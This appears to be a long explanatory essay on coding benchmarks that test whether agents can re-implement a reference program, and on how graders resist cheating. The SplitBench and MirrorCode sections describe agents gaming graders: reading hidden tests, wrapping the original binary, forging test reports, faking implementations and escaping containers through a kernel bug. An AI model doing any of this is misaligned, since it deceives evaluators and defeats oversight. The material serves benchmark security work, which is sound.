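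Interactive programs are awkward for a similar reason. The file manager nnn and the search tool fzf respond to single keystrokes and redraw the screen, and their output can depend on window size and how quickly the keys arrive. In a local container, the agent can operate them through tmux, but a relay has to carry a live terminal session in both directions. The networking tools would also need special treatment. If the agent starts a test server in its own container and tells a remote web client to connect to 127.0.0.1, the client will look for the server on its own machine instead of in the agent's container.

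Running the original on a second machine does not remove the need for access controls, because that machine still runs inputs chosen by the agent. If the original is the PHP interpreter, each input is itself a program and may open files. The second machine therefore needs a sandbox as strict as the agent's, and the account that runs the original there needs execute-only permission so that it cannot read the original. A second machine also cannot hide code that a program sends to its users. The web targets in the benchmark RecreationWorld, for example, expose their client code.

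For a program like cal, which takes a line of options and prints some text, a relay is easy to set up and protects the code better than permission bits do. A relay also makes sense if the original is a script or if the agent needs root access. But ProgramBench includes many programs that work on files, take over the screen or open network connections. For these, a local executable is much simpler and reproduces the program's behavior more faithfully. A second container on the same computer is a possible compromise. It avoids most of the delay and can share a folder with the agent's container, but it still needs a way to relay terminal sessions and network connections.

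### Should the agent have a decompiler?

After ProgramBench appeared, some readers asked why it prohibits decompilers. Its prompt calls the task "a reverse-engineering benchmark" but forbids the usual tools of reverse engineering. An engineer replacing a program whose source code is lost can still open the binary in Ghidra. On this view, the ban makes the task artificially hard.

The designers replied that they want to know how well language models can program from scratch when nobody gives them a structure, not how well they can stitch decompiled pieces together. Yang and colleagues similarly write in the paper that decompilation tries to recover the original implementation, whereas ProgramBench accepts any implementation that behaves the same.

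A decompiled version of the calendar program cal would contain a special case for September 1752, so an agent that read it would know that something unusual happens in that month. An agent that can only run the program has to know some history or think of trying old dates. In *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview published by Snorkel AI, a company that builds AI training data, John Yang says that ProgramBench "tests curiosity", meaning whether the model has probed the program enough. With a decompiler, the agent could find many special cases without probing. Decompiled code often lacks the original names of functions and variables, and it seldom compiles without repair. But it would still show the agent how the program is divided into functions, and the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can work out a structure of its own.

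The team blocked the internet partly because judges couldn't agree on what counted as cheating. That reason doesn't apply to decompilers, since an evaluator could permit them, so the case for banning them has to rest on what the benchmark should measure.

The ban is reasonable for a test of programming from scratch, but it makes the score a poor guide to some practical work. A company that wants to replace an old binary on its own computers would let the agent use every available tool, and the agent might then do better than its ProgramBench score suggests. The ban fits other situations well. Customers of an online service can send it requests but never receive the program that answers them, and clean-room engineers must not see the original code, even in decompiled form.

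Researchers can also measure reverse engineering separately. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) presents SRE-Bench, for which specialists wrote 19 programs from private specifications so that no model could have seen the source code. They compiled these into 262 binaries, many of them hardened with software that makes a program difficult to analyze without changing what it does. An evaluator could harden a reference program in the same way as a backup in case the file permissions fail. Hardening is the weaker protection because it only slows down analysis, whereas removing read permission prevents an ordinary user from reading the file.

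A benchmark could run the same tasks with and without a decompiler. Comparing the results would show how much of the difficulty lies in discovering what the program does and how much in writing a new one. To allow the decompiler, the evaluator would only have to change the executable's mode from 111 to 555 and delete the ban from the prompt.

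## How much can be learned about a program by running it?

Without the code, an agent can learn about a program only from its outputs, and any finite list of outputs fits more than one program. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved a precise version of this for machines with a finite number of internal states. Such a machine reads symbols one at a time, moving to a new state after each, and its output depends only on its current state. Moore showed that no finite set of experiments can identify such a machine if the experimenter doesn't know how many states it may have.

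Suppose an experimenter has tested a machine on many inputs of up to 1,000 symbols. There is always a second machine that counts the symbols it reads, behaves exactly like the first up to the 1,000th, and prints something different after that. It needs more states because it has to count, but it would have given the same results in every experiment. Longer experiments can't rule out every such machine, because a larger one can count further.

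Identification is possible in principle if the experimenter knows a limit on the program's number of states. If two machines with at most n states each ever behave differently, they do so on some input of at most 2n − 1 symbols, so the experimenter can try every input of that length. With 20 states and two possible symbols, that is 2³⁹ inputs, or about 550 billion. A program that uses one kilobyte of memory can have far more states, up to 2⁸¹⁹².

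### Membership and equivalence queries

The learner needs far fewer experiments if it can also ask whether a complete candidate program is correct. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. For a program with richer output, this corresponds to asking for P(x), the output on a particular input x. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete candidate Q and asks whether it is equivalent to P. The reply is either yes or a counterexample, an input on which Q and P disagree.

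An agent that runs the calendar program for February 1900 makes a membership query. If it could submit its own faulty calendar program and learn that the two programs differ on February 1900, that would be an equivalence query.

Angluin proved that a learner with both kinds of query can identify any finite-state machine exactly. To see how her algorithm, L*, works, suppose the hidden program reads a string of a's and b's and prints "yes" if the number of a's is a multiple of three. The learner first asks about the empty string (yes), a (no), b (yes), aa (no) and ab (no). A two-state machine that accepts only the strings with no a's fits all five answers. The learner submits this machine in an equivalence query and gets back the counterexample aaa, which the program accepts and the machine rejects.

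The strings a and aa lead to different states, contrary to the learner's assumption. Adding one more a to each gives aa, which the program rejects, and aaa, which it accepts. L* finds such differences with a table. Each row stands for a string the learner has tried, each column for an ending it can add, and each cell records whether the program accepts the string with that ending. The learner treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state until a new column separates them. Here it adds a column for the ending "a", which produces three distinct rows. Its next guess has three states and is correct.

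Every counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, so the learner can make at most 19 wrong guesses about a machine with 20 states. The number of membership queries between guesses also stays manageable. The blog post *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes a later version of the algorithm, whose running time is polynomial in the number of states and logarithmic in the length of the longest counterexample.

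These results depend on the equivalence query. The two-state guess matched every answer the learner had received, and the learner had no reason in its table to try aaa. A ProgramBench agent can make as many membership queries as it likes, but it can't make equivalence queries, so it has to find its own counterexamples.

### Random testing as a substitute

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) showed that a learner can replace the equivalence query with random testing. The learner draws random inputs and compares P's output on each with the output of its guess. A mismatch serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the guess. This limits the probability of accepting a bad guess, but doesn't prove that the guess is right.

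Let ε be the smallest rate of disagreement that the learner wants to detect, and δ the risk it is willing to take of missing it. If Q and P disagree on a random input with probability at least ε, then the probability that q independent random inputs all fail to reveal this is at most

(1 − ε)^q ≤ e^(−εq).

This is no more than δ if

q ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

A learner that makes several guesses takes this risk each time, so Angluin increases the number of inputs with every guess. For the i-th guess, it is

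qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

rounded up. The first guess then carries a risk of at most δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, and the total never exceeds δ. To detect a disagreement rate of 0.1% with a total risk of 5%, the learner needs 3,689 random inputs for its first guess and about 693 more for each guess after that. If one run takes 5 milliseconds, the original gets through the first batch in under 20 seconds.

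An agent with the reference program in its container can do this with a short script. This is McKeeman's differential testing, except that the candidate's author does the testing. However, the disagreement rate ε in the formula depends on how the agent draws its inputs. If the agent with the faulty calendar only draws years between 1950 and 2050, it never tests February 1900, and a million runs without a mismatch would be no evidence that its program handles that month correctly.

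### One input in four billion

A program that prints the absolute value of a 32-bit integer has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and on many machines a carelessly written version is wrong on exactly one of them. That input is −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer. The largest is 2,147,483,647, so the correct result doesn't fit in 32 bits and the program prints the negative number unchanged.

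An agent that tests random inputs without repeating any needs about 2³¹ (2.1 billion) queries on average to find this case. If it chooses each input without tracking earlier ones, the average doubles to 2³². At 5 milliseconds per run, 2³¹ queries take about four months. In the six hours that ProgramBench allows, an agent could make 4.3 million queries one after another, which gives it about a one in a thousand chance of finding the case. If it kept all 20 processors in its container busy, the chance would rise to about 2%.

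Angluin proved in 1988 that no method avoids this in the worst case. Her example is a hidden set that contains a single string of n binary digits. An adversary can answer "no" to every membership query until only one string remains, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Equivalence queries don't help if each guess has to name one particular string, because the counterexample can be the string the learner named. But if the learner may guess that the set is empty, the only possible counterexample is the hidden string, so one query is enough. An agent that wrote a correct absolute-value program and could make one true equivalence query would learn of the faulty case from the answer.

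A candidate that differs from the original on only one input in 2³², the smallest integer, is almost perfect when tested on random inputs. But test writers don't choose inputs at random, and the smallest integer is one of the first values an experienced tester tries. An agent that knows this can find the difference with one query. It would have no such shortcut if the special input were an arbitrary password.

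### Why real programs are easier

Most programs have more structure than a password check. The calendar program cal, for example, uses the older Julian calendar for dates before the change of September 1752. A candidate that uses the modern calendar throughout therefore prints the wrong weekdays for most earlier months. If the agent draws months at random from the years 1 to 9999, about one in seven will show a mismatch. If January 1700 shows a mismatch and January 1800 doesn't, the agent can find the last mismatched month, September 1752, by repeatedly halving the interval. The two dates are 1,200 months apart, so this takes at most 11 more queries.

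This works because one rule affects many neighboring inputs. For other parts of a program's behavior, nearby inputs give no clues. An option with a name of six lowercase letters has about 309 million possible spellings, and most wrong guesses lead to the same error message. Yang and colleagues therefore stress that the agent in ProgramBench does not probe blindly. It can look up the options in the manual and spend its queries on learning what they do. The manual also narrows down the combinations worth trying. A program with 30 on-off options has more than a billion combinations but only 435 pairs of options. If most surprises involve no more than two options, the agent can look for them by testing every pair, which takes seconds.

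Example files do for input formats what help text does for options. A PNG image begins with eight fixed bytes, so random data has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of getting past that check. An agent that fed a PNG program random data would learn how the program rejects bad files and nothing else. With one valid image, it can change the size or a few pixels and watch what happens. MirrorCode's visible tests serve the same purpose. (Whether the hidden tests ask only for behavior that an agent could discover like this depends on how their authors write them.)

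### CodeARC

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models infer small functions from their outputs. It gives the model both of Angluin's queries, in limited numbers. The hidden functions are 1,114 Python functions from three collections of programming exercises, averaging 9.5 lines. The model gets ten pairs of inputs and outputs but no description of the task. It may choose further inputs itself, within a budget of 30 pairs, and submit up to two guesses for testing.

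Program equivalence is undecidable, so Wei and colleagues approximate the equivalence query with two existing differential testing tools, Pynguin and Mokav. The tools analyze both the guess and the hidden function and generate inputs that might make them return different outputs. The model is then given either a pass or an input on which the two differ, along with both outputs. A problem counts as solved if the model's final guess passes, which means only that the tools found no difference, not that none exists.

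OpenAI's o3-mini solved the most functions of the 18 models (52.7%), followed by o1-mini (47.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%). No other model solved more than 34%. The weaker models used more input-output pairs. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 4.8% of the functions, used an average of 29.3 pairs, whereas o3-mini used 16.

Wei and colleagues examined o3-mini's first guess on each problem to see how far the ten given pairs determine the answer. The guess matched all ten pairs in 67.6% of cases but passed the differential test in only 38.9%. More than two-fifths of the guesses that matched every pair were therefore wrong, although the functions were only a few lines long. When they raised the budget from 10 pairs to 30, o3-mini's success rate rose slightly, from 51.3% to 56.1%. Allowing more calls to the differential test also improved results for all four models on which they tried it.

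One of their transcripts shows how a counterexample can reveal something about the hidden code. The hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different. The model's first version compared the items two at a time and matched the ten examples. The tester then found a list whose items Python cannot put into a set, its data type for collections without duplicates. The hidden function stopped with an error on this list, but the model's version did not. The model worked out that a version using a set would behave like the original, and rewrote its code that way.

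CodeARC also gives some evidence of how much a little documentation helps. The scores above are for functions with the neutral name `solution`. In a second version of the benchmark, the model sees each function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`. Seeing the real name raised the success rate of o3-mini from 52.7% to 59.5% and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, from 15.8% to 29.2%. The name may help because it describes what the function does or because it reminds the model of an exercise it saw in training, and the comparison can't separate these two effects.

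Training can improve performance somewhat. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the hidden code for similar problems, had it solve them and explain why it chose each query, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the transcripts. Llama's success rate rose from 19.3% to 25.3% when it could see the function's name, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% when it couldn't. Training seems to have made the model better at using names, but hardly better at working from outputs alone.

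### The Oracle benchmark

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model to find all the informative inputs itself, whereas in CodeARC the tester finds some of them. Its Oracle benchmark has 96 black boxes, 50 easy and 46 hard, of six types. In one type, the model investigates a short program and may ask for the values of its variables at marked points. The other types are circuits of logic gates, systems of moving objects, ciphers, guessing puzzles and opponents who follow a fixed strategy in a game.

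The model has 10 or 20 turns to explore, with one query per turn, or one or two complete matches in the games. It then has to predict what the black box will do with new inputs or, in the last two types, solve the puzzle or beat the opponent. It doesn't write a program. Yin and colleagues tried 32 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and 19 passed a qualifying round on three very simple boxes. OpenAI's o3 ranked first in five of the six types with 10 turns, and in four with 20. It scored above 70% on most types of easy box but only around 40% on most types of hard box.

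Doubling the number of turns raised the 19 models' scores by more than 10 points on average for programs, circuits and puzzles, but hardly at all for physics, ciphers and games. Yin and colleagues also gave the models a second attempt at most answers in the longer version, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from more exploration. They attribute the poor result in physics mainly to weak arithmetic, and the results in ciphers and games to inefficient exploration.

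A further experiment tested whether models use earlier answers to choose their next query. In one condition, the model had to make all its queries before seeing any answers. In the other, it saw each answer immediately, which should help because it could follow up on surprising results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same in both conditions on circuits and ciphers. On one circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time in both conditions, which shows little about how inputs interact. On a zigzag cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro started by encrypting single letters. Such a cipher normally rearranges the letters of a message, so encrypting a single letter reveals nothing. Both models then got every test question on this circuit and cipher wrong.

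Yin and colleagues conclude that none of the models they examined adapts its strategy to what it finds. That is a broad conclusion from three models and two types of task, and they acknowledge that their benchmark lacks a statistical analysis. They also tested language models without an agent's tools. An agent in ProgramBench wouldn't need a clever strategy for an eight-input circuit, because it can write a loop that tries all 256 settings in one command.

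Both benchmarks date from 2025, and developers have since replaced all the leading models in them, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gap between fitting the examples and matching the function is more likely to persist, partly because many different functions can fit the same ten examples.

### How agents query whole programs

ProgramBench has data on newer models and much larger programs. Yang and colleagues sorted the agents' actions into six categories by searching each command for keywords. They counted any command that ran or inspected the original program as probing. They examined four models closely: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Probing made up between 22.6% of turns (Opus 4.7) and 34.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), and was the second most common activity for all four models, after writing code.

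The agents used similar shares of their commands for probing, but some probed much more because they worked far longer. Sonnet 4.6 typed a median of 868 commands per task, Opus 4.7 typed 157, Gemini 3.1 Pro 92 and GPT 5.4 only 17. If the shares apply to a typical run, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each used a little over 30 commands to investigate the original, Sonnet 4.6 used 200 to 300, and GPT 5.4 used four to six. These estimates are rough, and one command can run the original hundreds of times. The keyword method could also miss some probing. If an agent writes a script that compares the two programs and later runs it by name, that command doesn't mention the original and may count as ordinary execution.

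The models also differed in when they probed. The Claude models alternated between probing and writing throughout their runs, while GPT 5.4 did nearly everything within its first 30 turns. The timing matters because an agent can learn what the original does from early queries, but it needs its own version to compare before it can look for counterexamples. GPT 5.4 typically wrote almost all of its code in a single turn, and in 39.5% of its runs it never modified an existing file, so it can hardly have used later comparisons to repair its program.

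A larger share of probing was not associated with better results. Opus 4.7 had the lowest share of the four models but performed best of all nine on the benchmark. The categories don't separate queries that test a specific suspicion from queries that repeat an example in the manual, and Yang and colleagues don't report how probing relates to the score within any one model.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for the behavior that agents missed. Each run allowed up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs the agent submitted its program before reaching either limit, when it could still have made more queries. Only one run used up its steps, and most of the runs that ran out of time were by Claude Opus 4.6.

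## How is a submission graded without trusting it?

To check whether a candidate behaves like the reference program, an evaluator has to run code that the agent wrote. Even after the agent has stopped working, that code can act on anything in the environment where it runs. It may be able to read the hidden tests or rewrite the file that records the results, if either is there. In ProgramBench, even building the candidate carries this risk, because the agent supplies the build script.

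In symbols, let x be a hidden input, and let E be everything else the candidate can reach while it runs, such as files, other programs and anything left over from earlier tests. In the worst case, the candidate has taken over the whole environment and can return any output f(x, E) that it is able to compute. It passes if

f(x, E) = P(x) for every x in T.

If the environment E contains the expected outputs, the candidate f can look them up. If E contains the reference program, f can run it. If E contains neither, f has to work out P(x) from the input and whatever the agent put into the submission. This reasoning holds only if a trusted component outside E compares f's output with P(x), since a candidate that can write its own verdict doesn't need P(x).

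### Deleting the original

In ProgramBench, the original program sits in the agent's workspace, so an agent could submit it with a thin wrapper. Yang and colleagues prevent this by deleting every file whose hash matches the original's before grading. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It doesn't depend on the file's name or location, so renaming or moving the original doesn't hide it. Mode 111 doesn't prevent renaming, because renaming changes the folder's list of names, not the file. A wrapper then fails the tests because the program it calls no longer exists.

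A hash match can miss a copy that differs in any way from the original. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, points out that comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical bit for bit, not whether they differ by one bit or are unrelated. The search would therefore overlook a compressed copy, a copy with one byte added, or another build of the same program. It would also overlook a copy split into pieces, which the build script could reassemble after the deletion.

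To make an altered copy, however, the agent must first read the original, which the execute-only permission is meant to prevent. Deletion is still needed to remove unaltered copies, which the agent can move around. If the permission fails, deletion won't help much. Git, for example, compresses the files it stores, so a copy in the workspace's version history would have a different hash from the original and wouldn't be deleted. An evaluator who keeps that history for grading has to make sure that the executable isn't in it.

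Even after deleting the original program, the evaluator has to keep the candidate from reading the hidden tests, because their source code contains the expected values. ProgramBench's tests are Python functions that start the candidate as a separate process and check what it does. In one published example, for the database program DuckDB, the test writes a small table to a file, has the candidate import it, and checks that a query returns the name Bob and not Alice. Because the candidate is a separate process, it can't simply change the test's variables in memory, as it could if the test loaded the agent's code as a library. But the test and the candidate exchange files, so they share at least part of a file system, and the candidate could read the test's source code if it had access. The evaluator can prevent this, for example, by running the candidate under an account without permission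 to open that code.

### A sandbox without the original

To score a MirrorCode submission, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the reference program, so scoring doesn't rely on finding and deleting copies of that program. Background processes and altered tools stay in the agent's old container. A copy of the reference program could reach the scoring sandbox only inside the submitted code, and the agent would have had to read the program to put it there.

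In the scoring sandbox, the candidate receives a test's input and prints its answer. A scoring process outside the sandbox compares the logged output, as a string, with what the original program printed. The expected output is never in the sandbox, so a candidate that took complete control of the sandbox could still only print output, as any program can. That output could come from a lookup table, so some of the tests are hidden.

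Comparing strings is also one of the safest ways for a grader to handle output from a hostile program, because the grader doesn't have to interpret the text. A grader that parses a complicated format may contain a bug that malicious output can trigger. Even a plain comparison needs a length limit, or a candidate could print until the grader ran out of memory.

When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded, but the weight of that result depends on how many attempts they made. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

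p ≈ 3/n,

so 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%, and 300 failures with a rate of up to about 1%. The result also applies only to the scaffold that the agents used. If the designers give the agent a new tool, they have to repeat the test.

### Why a clean container is not enough

MirrorCode's grading can be this simple because in every task the candidate prints something and the grader compares it with a recorded answer. In most coding benchmarks, the tests load the agent's code, call its functions and report whether the results were right, so the verdict comes from the same environment as the code under test. Houlamy and colleagues report that BenchJack, an automated tool for auditing benchmarks, reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving their tasks.

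Running the tests in a clean container removes anything the agent left behind, but the agent's code runs again as soon as the tests load it. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues moved the tests to a separate container with a clean image and repeatedly strengthened them against attack. An attacker that could read the tests still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

In October 2026, Harbor, the framework for running agent evaluations, added the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code under an unprivileged account inside the grading container. The expected answers are in the same container, but file permissions keep the code from reading them. Like mode 111, this defense relies on file permissions, so it depends on the kernel and on a correct configuration. Each task's author also has to decide whether to use the Worker.

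Programming competitions have run untrusted code for decades. Houlamy and colleagues cite a survey by Mareš, who recommends separating the trusted parts of a competition's grader from the submissions and connecting the two only through a narrow interface. In a competition, a submission is one program that the grader compiles and runs, but a coding agent may have changed any file in its working environment. Grading an agent therefore first requires deciding which changes count as its submission.

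### SplitBench, from challenge to verdict

In SplitBench, the agent works in one environment, its code runs in another, and the grader is outside both. Only the grader has the expected answers. The design assumes that the agent may have read all the grading code, but the hidden data (the expected answers and unpublished test inputs) and a random seed that the operator chooses for each run must stay secret.

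The running example is a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks in existing code. The agent has to change the interpreter for ABS, a Go program that runs scripts in the ABS language, so that slices accept a step. `[::2]` should take every second item and `[::-1]` should reverse the order, so `"abcdef"[::2]` must give "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file contains this expression, the value "ace" and the comparison, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's interpreter.

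In SplitBench, the agent edits the interpreter in its own environment, where it can try out any expressions it likes. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the files in the task's scope with the original image and collects the ones that have changed. The scope is the set of folders meant for the agent's work, which here is the interpreter's repository without its test files and build cache. The collected files are the candidate, which excludes any system tools the agent altered or processes it left running.

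SplitBench then copies the candidate's files onto a fresh copy of the original image and builds the interpreter. The build runs the agent's code, so SplitBench gives it no test inputs. SplitBench saves the result as a snapshot and starts each case from its own copy of that snapshot. A case is a test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. SplitBench destroys the copy when the case ends, so a candidate can't carry information or altered files from one case to the next. This isolation matters for a task that Houlamy and colleagues found in another benchmark, where one half of the candidate could tamper with the other half before the tests reached it.

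The grader consists of two functions, `plan` and `judge`. `plan` reads the hidden data, which pairs each input with its expected value. It puts the input, for example `"abcdef"[::2]`, into a challenge, which is the message sent to the environment where the candidate runs, and keeps the expected value, "ace". The candidate first receives the expression in this challenge and can't pass it on to anyone, because the environment has no network access.

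Inside the environment, a small program called the adapter gives the expression to the agent's interpreter and returns the result, which should be a string with the value "ace". The adapter doesn't have the expected values or judge correctness, but SplitBench still treats it as compromised because the candidate may have replaced it. The adapter's report must be a single piece of structured data below a size limit, with only the fields that the task allows. SplitBench itself records which case each report came from, so a candidate can't pass off one case's results as another's.

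Finally, `judge` compares the report with the value that the grader kept. For this input, it requires a string equal to "ace". For another input, which uses a step of zero, it requires an error whose message begins with the expected text. The original benchmark had 12 tests for this task, with 109 inputs in total, and the converted task covers them in four cases. The candidate passes only if every case passes.

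A candidate that takes over the adapter can't pass by reporting that all the tests succeeded, because the grader expects 109 results and compares each one with its own records. If the adapter crashes, times out or sends a malformed report, the case fails just as it would for a wrong answer. An attempt is invalid only if the infrastructure fails, such as when a container won't start, and an invalid attempt never counts as a pass.

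The grader also has to be protected from the data it reads. While checking one conversion, a reviewer found that the grader used a number reported by the candidate to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. Houlamy and colleagues now run every grader in its own process with limits on time and memory. In some tasks, the agent only has to write its answer to a file, such as the best move in a chess position, so the grader compares the file's contents without running anything.

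While the agent works, it can reach its language model only through a relay that holds the account's credentials. By default, the relay forwards model requests but blocks the provider's web search and file storage.

A reference-program task would need much less code. The challenge would contain a command line and any input files, the adapter would run the candidate and return its output, and `judge` would compare that output with the recorded output of P. For the ABS task, the adapter was 57 lines of Python and 244 of Go, and the grader was 259 lines of Python.

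### Does the conversion change the grades?

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and succeeded with 180. They used one Claude Opus 5.5 agent to write each conversion and another to look for ways to break it. The reviewing agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, including security problems in 67. The median cost was about $10 per task at public prices. Of the other 22 tasks, 14 were incompatible with the design, for example because the agent had to leave a server running or meet a speed target. The rest failed for practical reasons, such as their size.

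A secure grader is of little use if it grades honest work differently from the original (native) grader. To check for such differences, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt each converted task four times, twice under each grader. They then graded the files from every attempt with the other grader. They left out five tasks whose native tests depend on something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve. The graders agreed on 1,356 of the 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%.

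The agents passed about 73% of tasks overall, so two graders would agree roughly 60% of the time by chance. Correcting for that gives a kappa of about 0.97. ProgramBench's panel of judges reached 0.57, but it had to decide whether an agent's behavior was legitimate, which is harder than deciding whether its code worked, as these graders did.

In five of the 18 disagreements, the native tests had crashed and the native grader had counted them as passed. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files. The native grader ran those files, whereas SplitBench always uses the benchmark's own tests. The last disagreement involved a program whose result varied with timing. The 98.7% agreement rate excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because two conversions wrongly rejected a certain kind of file. If all seven counted as disagreements, the rate would be 98.2%.

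### Attacks by an agent that has read the grader

Before accepting a conversion, Houlamy and colleagues also tested it against attacks that the converting agent had written for that task. The native graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. Rejecting these attacks was a condition for accepting a conversion, so the test is weak evidence for SplitBench. It is better evidence of how easily an agent can tamper with the native graders.

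A more demanding test came afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 received each task with the instruction to get a passing verdict without solving it. It made one attempt per task with limited knowledge, meaning a description of SplitBench's design, and one with full knowledge, which added the adapter and the grader's code. It never had the expected answers. The model's own safeguards against misuse stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 117 of the 139 completed attempts with limited knowledge (84%) and 126 of the 168 with full knowledge (75%). The other 64 passed, for these reasons:

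| Why the attempt passed | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| All passes | 22 of 139 | 42 of 168 |

Weak tests explain 47 of the 64 passes, spread over 34 tasks. In one of these tasks, the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. When Houlamy and colleagues ran the 47 submissions through the native graders, 40 also passed, and the other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. SplitBench leaves each task's tests unchanged, so their gaps remain. Full knowledge helped the attacker mainly because the grader's code shows what the tests don't check.

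Both conversion errors were simple oversights. One conversion didn't grade the server the agent was supposed to set up, and in the other, a comment in the grader's code revealed the expected answer. The reviewing agent had approved both. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that anyone who converts a benchmark without such an attack campaign have a person read every conversion.

The three faked implementations worked because the adapter has to load the agent's code to test it. Once loaded, the code took over the adapter and supplied acceptable answers without implementing the required feature. In one case, it passed the work to an existing library that had the feature. In another, the expected results were simple outcomes, such as an error, that the attacker could work out from the task and the grader's code. The ABS task is harder to fake this way because the grader requires many specific values.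 A reference-program benchmark requires even more, since the right answer can be pages of text.

No attempt passed by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench itself. If all 307 completed attempts counted as independent trials, the formula above would put the success rate of such attacks below about 1% for an attacker of this strength. But the attacker was instructed not to escape its container, gain extra privileges, or attack the relay or the host machine. Houlamy and colleagues added these limits because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it, and they reviewed those parts of the system by hand. The campaign therefore provides good evidence about the separation between running a submission and judging it, but little evidence about the container's security.

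The same attacker also targeted the native graders. The model's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the remaining 96, which may therefore not be typical, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files.

### What the design has to trust

SplitBench runs on Docker, whose containers share the host's kernel. An agent that exploits a kernel bug can escape its container, and then none of the boundaries hold. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did this with a publicly known Linux bug and gained root access to the host. An evaluator can instead use lightweight virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench to allow this without other changes.

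An evaluator needs both isolation and a separate grader, because they deal with different problems. Isolation is meant to stop a candidate from breaking out of its environment, but most attacks on grading use access that the benchmark has granted. If the expected answers are in the environment where the candidate runs, the candidate can read them however strong the isolation is.

The conversions make one exception to the rule against trusting test reports. Most DeepSWE tasks have regression tests, in some cases thousands, which check that the agent hasn't broken existing features. Converting each one would have been a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the original test program's report on them. A candidate could forge that report to hide that it had broken existing features, but it would still have to produce the right values for the new feature. Benchmarks that compare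 recorded outputs, such as MirrorCode, don't need this exception because all their tests have the same form.

The grader also can't detect how the candidate produced its output. A candidate for the calendar task could call Python's standard calendar module instead of working out the weekdays itself. Most people would consider that ordinary programming. (It would fail on September 1752, because the module applies the modern calendar to all dates.) But if the grading sandbox contained another complete version of cal, a candidate could pass its input to that program and print the result. ProgramBench's rules forbid this, but the output would match an honest solution's. The grading image should therefore contain neither the reference program nor any other program that does the same job. In SplitBench's attack campaign, several candidates passed by handing their work to a compiler or another tool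 already in the image.

Someone has to read the transcript or the code to find out how an agent reached its result. SplitBench keeps a trusted record of every request to the language model for this purpose. Houlamy and colleagues recommend using such a review to inform a person's decision, not to change the verdict automatically, because the agent writes much of its own transcript and could mislead an automated reviewer.

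### When reading the binary is the task

In a reference-program benchmark, the evaluator has to protect both the program's code and the grader's secrets. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) protects only the secrets. It uses crackmes, small programs that people write as exercises in reverse engineering. A typical crackme asks for a password and accepts or rejects it. The agent gets the compiled program and has to find an input that the program accepts. It may take the program apart however it likes, and its container comes with Ghidra, debuggers and tracing tools. ProgramBench's prompt forbids the agent to use any of these tools on the reference program.

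The agent works in a container without network access and submits a small file containing its answer. The grader runs outside the container and tries the answer on an untouched copy of the program, so the agent gains nothing by altering its own copy to accept every password. The valid passwords and other grading data never enter the container.

Some tasks require a key generator, a script that computes the right serial number for any username. An agent could find one valid pair and write a script that prints that serial number every time, so the grader runs the script on usernames the agent hasn't seen. This means the evaluator is again running the agent's code, which needs its own sandbox, away from the secrets. A password is only data, so the grader can try it on the program without running anything the agent wrote.

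David and Gervais tested three models on 12 programs they had generated for the benchmark and eight public ones, with five minutes per task and up to three submissions. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 new programs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. Of the eight public programs, GPT-5.5 solved three, Claude Opus 4.7 solved two and Kimi K2 solved one.

No model submitted a wrong answer in these runs, and every failure was a timeout without a submission. In most of these tasks, the agent can check a password by typing it into the program. An agent in ProgramBench can also run the original program, but running it on one more input can't show that the agent's own version is finished.

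## Where do the hidden tests come from, and what do they miss?

A reference program makes hidden tests easy to write. For the calendar program cal, a person chooses an input, such as February 1900, runs cal on it and saves the printed calendar as the expected output, without needing to know the leap-year rule. The same procedure works for a video converter whose output nobody could calculate by hand.

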